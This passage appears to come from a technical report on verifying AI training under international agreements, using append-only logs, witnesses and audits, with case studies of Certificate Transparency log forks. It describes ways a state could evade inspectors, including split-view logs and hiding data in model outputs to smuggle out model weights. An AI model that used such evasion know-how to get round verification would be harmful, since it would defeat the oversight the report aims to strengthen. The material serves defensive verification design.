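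Both auditors sign because each chain passes every check. Random challenges find nothing, since every step in both chains is genuine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would normally detect extra steps by comparing the length of the chain with the number of exchanges between servers that the tap has counted, but here the numbers agree at both sites. The opening proof shows that the developer correctly ran one step from the committed initial weights. The basic design does not prove where those weights came from, though the paper mentions a possible extension that would.

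An auditor who knew about both runs could demand proof that the second had not started from the first run's final weights. With a split view, auditors A and B each see a log with only one of the runs, so they have no reason to ask. A shared log would give them a reason to ask, but they would still need the proof.

When two auditors check the same run, both should sign the same commitment, number of steps and terminal anchor before either reveals a seed. They could then combine their seeds as in the coin-flip protocol. Even if one auditor had secretly given its seed to the state, the state could not predict the combined seed as long as the other auditor had kept its seed secret.

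Freezing the chain only at the end also requires a lot of storage. To answer a challenge about any step, the developer must either keep the weights from every step or be able to recreate them exactly. For Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 snapshots of 810 gigabytes each would fill 81 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore describe a version in which the auditor freezes and checks the run in shorter windows, after which the developer can delete the old data. A window of 100 steps would need 81 terabytes. Windows of this length would also give two auditors about 1,000 signed values to compare during the run, instead of one at the end.

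### The ideal bulletin board

Cryptographers often prove a protocol secure by assuming that some of its parts work perfectly. If the protocol needs a public record, they usually assume an ideal bulletin board. *Accountable Bulletin Boards* (Graf, Küsters and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a broadcast channel with memory. Everyone receives each message, and nobody can later remove it.

Most research on bulletin boards concerns electronic voting. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists four properties a board must have: anyone can read it, nobody can remove or change a ballot, all observers see the same contents, and it remains available. It also notes that security definitions typically assume an honest board.

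Designers have not always stated this assumption. *A Peered Bulletin Board for Robust Use in Verifiable Voting Systems* (2014) calls it "generally implicit" and quotes the view that nobody knew how to build a secure board. The paper was part of the work on a system for the 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia. *vVote* (2014) explains that the system had one board to answer voters immediately and another to publish a fixed record about once a day. Officials would announce a hash of the daily record in a newspaper or on the radio so that everyone could check that they had the same record.

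*Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting* (Hirschi, Schmid and Basin, 2020) describes attacks on three voting protocols, Belenios, Civitas and Helios, that earlier security analyses had missed because they assumed an ideal board. A dishonest board can leave some votes out of the count and show each affected voter a version that still contains that voter's ballot, so voters who check their own ballots find nothing wrong. The state in the two-site example deceives its inspectors in the same way.

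Replacing an ideal component with a real one is called composition. A security proof still holds after the replacement only if the real component provides every guarantee that the proof assumes. A training log gets the append-only property from its hash tree, but it needs witnesses or anchors to ensure that all readers see the same contents, and it stays available only if the state keeps answering requests.

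Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose design relies on such a board, also limit their claims to proofs checked one after another in a single audit. They do not claim that the proofs remain secure when run alongside arbitrary other protocols.

The chance that the combined system fails is at most the sum of two probabilities:

```
P(undetected cheating) ≤ P(checks fail, given one history)
                       + P(readers accept more than one history)
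```

If random sampling has a 0.0043% chance of missing the cheating, and there is a 1% chance that enough witnesses are corrupt to split the log, the total chance of missing the cheating is about 1%. Checking ten times as many training steps would hardly change that total, so an additional independent witness would be a better use of money for verification.

A protocol that does not depend on an honest board may also be possible. *Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board* (Rausch, Huber and Kuesters, 2025) presents the first voting system proved verifiable even if the board is entirely malicious. A similar result for training would let the parties rely less on witnesses, but it would have to cover inspectors who can each check only part of a state's activity.

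### What a single shared history cannot reveal

Even an ideal bulletin board would guarantee only that all inspecting parties read the same log, and a state could still leave a run out of it. At a known site, the parties could find the missing run through chip accounting or unexplained network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also suggests filling the chips' memory with random data and then asking for random parts of it. If the chips answer correctly and fast enough, they have no room left for a hidden workload. This check would take tens of minutes for a few hundred chips, or hours if it included the solid-state drives. It would miss a run that the state had finished the day before, because it covers only what is in memory at the time.

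An audit can also miss false entries if there are very few of them. In a run of 100,000 steps, 1,000 random challenges have only a 1% chance of finding a single false step. Present designs also cannot check some kinds of work. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

A log entry that looks genuine might also conceal secret data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a state could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's output, because re-execution has to tolerate small numerical differences. At that rate, a centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The log would still correctly describe these outputs as replies to customers. Making the computation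 exactly repeatable would largely close this channel.

Undeclared sites are the hardest to address, since taps, attestation and chip accounting require the inspecting parties to know where the chips are. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate goal and would rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully.

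A shared log would make whistleblowers' tips easier to use. If a whistleblower reported a large run at a certain site in March, every inspecting party could look for it under the same tree head. The state could not secretly add the run to the log it showed the party that had received the tip, because witnesses would already have cosigned the log without it.

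## Proving a split and telling cheating from malfunction

If a state has signed two tree heads that cannot belong to the same history, the signatures prove that its log has forked. But the state can still blame a faulty server. Certificate logs have forked several times, and in the known cases the cause probably was a fault.

### The record of log failures

Andrew Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a monitor that watches certificate logs for website owners. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (2025), counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log:

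| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log never added an entry it had promised to include | 6 | 6 |
| Log added entries after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes one failure to a security breach and none to a dishonest operator. All four cases of inconsistent tree heads began with a mistake. In 2016 an operator used the same key for a real log and a test log. In 2017 another restored an old backup, and in 2020 a third connected a test system to two real logs. Each time, the real key signed a tree built from the wrong data.

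Sunlight, a newer log program, has a safeguard that detects reused keys and stops two machines from writing to the same log. Ayer estimates that this and two other changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A treaty could require similar safeguards, which would make accidents rarer and make it harder to excuse cheating as a malfunction.

The count is a poor guide to how often states would cheat. The operator of a certificate log usually gains little from a fork, and the count excludes any split view that nobody noticed.

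### Two minutes at Venafi

On 28 February 2017, Amazon's storage service broke down, and backups of a log run by the security company Venafi began to fail. The log kept growing and at 18:42 GMT published a tree head for 90,167 entries. An automatic system then shut down the log's server. That evening a replacement server loaded the last good backup, taken at 17:36, and signed a tree head for 90,161 entries. Venafi stopped the server about two minutes after this tree head appeared.

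Ayer (2017) reported the fork the same day in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*. The log's consistency proof between the two sizes was invalid, and the certificate at position 90,160 had changed since Cert Spotter last recorded it. Nine monitors had received the bad tree head. Google's two monitors missed it because they had checked the log just before and just after.

Venafi published the six certificates missing from the bad tree and showed where the other four had gone. The two trees agree up to position 90,156. After that, the bad tree has four entries and the good tree has ten, including the same four in different positions.

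Laurie argued that Chrome should keep the log because no certificate had disappeared and software could ignore one bad tree head. Ayer replied that monitors holding that tree head were already rejecting the log's new entries, and that gossip would keep it in circulation forever. He also wrote that Venafi's actions were "indistinguishable from those of a malicious log". A dishonest operator could hide false certificates from monitors and, if caught, blame an operational problem.

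Thirteen days after the first failure, a new server found no backup, started with an empty database and signed a tree head for zero entries. Ryan Sleevi, writing for Chrome, praised Venafi's openness but thought it right "to err on the side of caution". Ayer later listed the 2017 fork as fatal.

### A test system at TrustAsia

Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported a similar fork in a log run by the Chinese certificate authority TrustAsia. On 4 November 2020 the log signed a tree head for 228,935 entries, but its root differed from the root at that size in Cert Spotter's own record of the log.

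Kurt Roeckx, who collects tree heads, found that the log had passed that size two weeks earlier. The log had signed a normal tree head for 454,600 entries a third of a second after the bad one.

TrustAsia explained that it had cloned its production system for stress tests, then connected a test machine to the real system by mistake. Some real submissions ended up in the test database. Al Cutter of Google added that the software would normally have rejected requests meant for another tree, but the clone had the same internal identifiers as the original. TrustAsia's engineers had noticed many errors and at first blamed heavy traffic. They found the wrong connection a day later. The mistake affected two of the company's logs, and Chrome retired both.

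Outsiders could check parts of this account. According to TrustAsia, the last promises in the test copies of two other logs dated from 02:32 UTC on 21 October. Roeckx's collection shows that the forked log reached 228,935 entries between 02:30 and 02:34 UTC that day, so the bad tree head is consistent with a clone made at that time.

The timing fits less well. TrustAsia wrote that the test machine went online at about 21:40 Chinese time on 4 November, but the bad tree head is timestamped 20:21. None of the replies in the discussion mentioned the discrepancy. It may be a slip in a hurried report, but treaty inspectors would want an explanation.

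### A damaged log that had not split

A log can fail its checks even though every reader has the same view. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes such a case. In June 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and computed a root that did not match the signed one. Ayer traced the error to a single entry. The operator said one bit had flipped before the log signed the tree head, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

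Ayer tested this by computing the entry's correct hash and flipping each of its bits in turn. One of the flips produced the hash in the tree. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required finding an entry with the damaged hash.

The test also made it very unlikely that the operator was hiding something. In practice, nobody can find a second entry whose hash differs from the first entry's by only one bit, so the damaged hash could not have come from a secret certificate. If a state blamed a flipped bit for an error in its training log, inspectors could run the same test once the state revealed the entry.

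### Whom the evidence can blame

A proven fork does not show what the operator was hiding. Treitz and Künnemann examined this problem in their 2026 analysis of Certificate Transparency. They modelled the rules each party follows in Tamarin, a program that automatically analyses security protocols. Tamarin assumes that hashes and signatures are unbreakable and that the attacker controls the network. In the model, certification authorities, logs and monitors can all be corrupt. A corrupt log can compute any number of histories, but it cannot forge a proof about any of them.

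The property they tested is accountability. If a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence must identify everyone whose misconduct caused this and nobody else. The results below assume an honest monitor that knows which certificates are genuine:

| What the monitor receives | Whom it can blame if the log is honest | Whom it can blame if the log is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the log shows it | The authority | Possibly nobody |
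| Certificates and signed promises from browsers | The authority | The authority and the log |
| Tree heads from browsers | The authority | Only the log |

The first row describes a plain log. If a corrupt log hides the false certificate from the monitor, the monitor has no reason to blame either the authority or the log.

The second row describes audits of log promises. The samples that Chrome sends Google include the certificates themselves, so the log can no longer hide a false one. If browsers audit one certificate in 10,000, the formula for random challenges gives the monitor a 63% chance of detecting an attack that used 10,000 false certificates.

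Auditing fails if the monitor ignores what it receives. Treitz and Künnemann show that others could blame the monitor too if it signed receipts, but nobody has turned this into a practical proposal.

The third row describes gossip. Suppose a corrupt log shows a browser a tree that contains certificate X and shows the monitor a different tree without X. The browser sends its tree head to the monitor, and the log's failure to prove the two trees consistent reveals that it has equivocated. But the tree head is only a hash, and the log can refuse to disclose the entries behind it, so the monitor cannot tell whether X was a false certificate or a harmless one.

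For a training log, this implies that two conflicting tree heads prove a breach of the duty to keep a single log, but not that the state exceeded a limit on training. Applying the reasoning about certificates to treaties is an inference, as are the remedies that follow from it. An agreement should make equivocation a violation in itself, because the parties may never be able to prove any violation it hides.

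Parties that keep full copies of the log can at least find exactly where their copies differ. Inspectors who see a run on site could also demand the state's signed promise to log it. They could later use that promise to show which run was missing from another party's copy, as Google can with a certificate.

### "Our server failed"

Chrome can retire a log without asking why it forked, and it invited TrustAsia to apply again with a new one. Treaty partners do not have this option, and it would be absurd to end an agreement over a bad backup. They would have to judge whether the fork was deliberate. No source studies how to do this for a training log, but a comparison of the known accidents with the earlier example of two sites and one cap suggests some tests:

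| | Venafi | TrustAsia | State with two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the false branch last? | About two minutes | One known tree head | As long as the agreement |
| Who received it? | Whoever asked at the time | Apparently whoever asked at the time | Always the same inspector |
| Could one reader notice alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What differed? | Missing and reordered certificates | Data in a test database | Which site was training |

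The most useful evidence is probably who received which branch. Suppose two servers hold different histories by accident, and the system sends each request to one of them at random. An inspector who fetches a tree head every week for 12 weeks has a 1 in 2,048 chance of always reaching the same server. The chance that two inspectors would each do so is about one in four million. An inspector would almost certainly switch branches and see a consistency proof fail, which is how Ayer found both forks without comparing tree heads with anyone. If inspectors discover a fork only when they compare tree heads after months of valid proofs, somebody has probably been deliberately sending them to different branches.

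The state could reply that many websites deliberately send each visitor to the same server every time. An agreement could remove this excuse by requiring the state to send each tree head to all parties in a single message.

A short fork can be deliberate. A state that wants one inspector to certify a single quarter needs the false branch only while that inspector is reading the log. The inspector's next consistency check would fail, but by then the certificate of compliance might already be public. A two-minute fork that reached only one party on the day of certification would be more suspicious than one that reached nine readers at random.

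Witnesses would make malfunction a much weaker excuse for a split view. All three bad tree heads from Venafi and TrustAsia covered fewer entries than ones the same logs had already signed: 90,161 after 90,167, zero after 91,945, and 228,935 after 454,589. Witnesses would have refused to cosign any of them, so the accidents would not have caused split views. If both branches of a training log have a quorum of cosignatures, several witnesses must also have failed or colluded, so a faulty server cannot be the whole explanation.

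In 2017 Ayer wanted Chrome to disqualify every log that signed inconsistent tree heads, whatever the cause. An agreement could also treat every fork as a breach but vary the consequences. A state that quickly reported a short fork and explained every difference might only have to repair its log. Repeated accidents would deserve closer inspection, but they would not prove intent, as Venafi's two failures within two weeks show.

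To repair the split, the parties could adopt Laurie's suggestion and agree to ignore the bad tree head. They would all sign a record naming it and the last tree head they had in common, and the state would add this record to the log. Ayer objected that monitors on the web would need to keep old tree heads to go back to a point before the fork. A small group of governments could easily keep them.

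### Opening both branches

The entries that differ are the best evidence of what the state was doing. Venafi's were certificates that anyone could read, but a training log contains only commitments. The agreement therefore needs a procedure for opening them, settled before anyone has been accused:

1. The party that finds the fork sends both signed tree heads to all the others, and the state must preserve both branches.
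2. The state hands over every entry in both branches, still in the form of hashes. The parties compute both roots to make sure that nothing is missing.
3. The parties identify the positions at which the branches differ.
4. The state opens the differing entries from both branches in a guarded facility, and inspectors compare them with site visits, network taps and re-run workloads.
5. If the state misses a deadline, the parties treat the hidden entries as violations of the training limit.

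The third step is quick even without a full copy of the log. The parties start at the root, compare the two hashes below it in each tree, and repeat this on the side that differs. If one entry has changed in a log of a million, they find it after about twenty rounds.

In the two-site example, the fourth step would produce two contradictory records for each site, one describing training and the other inference, so at least one record in each pair must be false. After an accident like Venafi's, both branches would contain the same records in a different order. The state might have to open the commitments to show that the records match, because two commitments to the same run have unrelated hashes if they include different random numbers.

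Without the fifth step, a guilty state would do best to refuse, like the corrupt log in Treitz and Künnemann's analysis. The rule could punish an honest state that had really lost its records, so the agreement should require backups in at least two places. It should also limit the opening to entries that differ. Otherwise a rival could use a fork as a pretext to see the state's secrets, and would therefore have a reason to fabricate one.

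### Framing an honest state

A thief with the state's signing key could forge evidence of a split. Ayer's count includes one compromised key, from 2020. Browsers retired that log but continued to count its old promises towards the number each certificate needs, even though a thief could have forged them. Browsers could accept this risk because each certificate also needed a promise from a log still in good standing. Treaty partners would lack that safeguard because they would have only the state's own log.

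A forger might not even need the key to make an honest log appear guilty. Treitz and Künnemann warn that an attacker who controls the network could replay an old message from the log, causing an inclusion check to fail. Certificate logs prevent this by using authenticated connections. Because of this risk, treaty partners should accept signed and dated tree heads as evidence, but not one inspector's record of a failed request.

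Cosignatures can protect an innocent state as well as its inspectors. Suppose there are ten witnesses, the quorum is seven, and the state has submitted its real tree head to all ten. The honest witnesses will refuse a conflicting head, so a thief with the state's key needs seven corrupt witnesses to create convincing evidence of a split. If the state stopped after collecting seven cosignatures, the thief could get three from the remaining witnesses and would need only four corrupt ones. An honest state should therefore submit every tree head to every witness.

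A thief who reached the witnesses first would reveal the theft, because the witnesses would then refuse the state's next genuine tree head. The agreement should require the state to report a stolen key immediately, and should not let it wait until another party accuses it before reporting a theft and disowning everything it has signed.

### Signatures that age

Parties to a long treaty may need to rely on signatures that are decades old. If someone breaks the signature scheme in the treaty's twentieth year, they can forge a tree head dated to the fifth year. The state could then dismiss genuine old tree heads as forgeries. To prevent both, each party should timestamp every signed tree head when it arrives, for example in a public blockchain. A genuine tree head would then have a timestamp from before the break, which a later forgery would lack.

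This works only if people know roughly when the scheme became unsafe. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government but named no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

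Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three days earlier US agencies had also seen no "immediate and widespread threat". On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed research results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's statement names no algorithms either, and warns against confusing the undisclosed findings with the lattice cryptography research that Anthropic published in November.

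Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the findings affect any signature scheme used for logs. A state accused of equivocation could exploit this uncertainty by claiming that someone forged its signature with a secret method. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so the other parties might struggle to find anyone free to confirm or refute the claim. The claim would be especially persuasive from a rival of the United States, because the US government knows about the weaknesses and the rival does not.

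New signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in regular use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), it takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and lets the attacker recover keys and sign messages of their choice. Someone with such an attack on a training log's signature scheme could frame the state without stealing its key.

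A training log could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures on every tree head, from schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. IPng Networks already publishes two public keys for each of its testing and staging witnesses. One is for ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, and the other is for Ed25519, an older scheme. The company plans to replace the keys every year and to support both witnesses until December 2029. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so seven of them would add about 17 kilobytes to a weekly tree head.

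Replacing keys every year limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, but inspectors must keep the old public keys to check old tree heads. Someone who obtained a retired private key could still forge a tree head dated to the years when the key was valid. The state and its witnesses should therefore destroy their old private keys, and the parties should reject any newly presented tree head dated to those years unless it has a timestamp made at the time.
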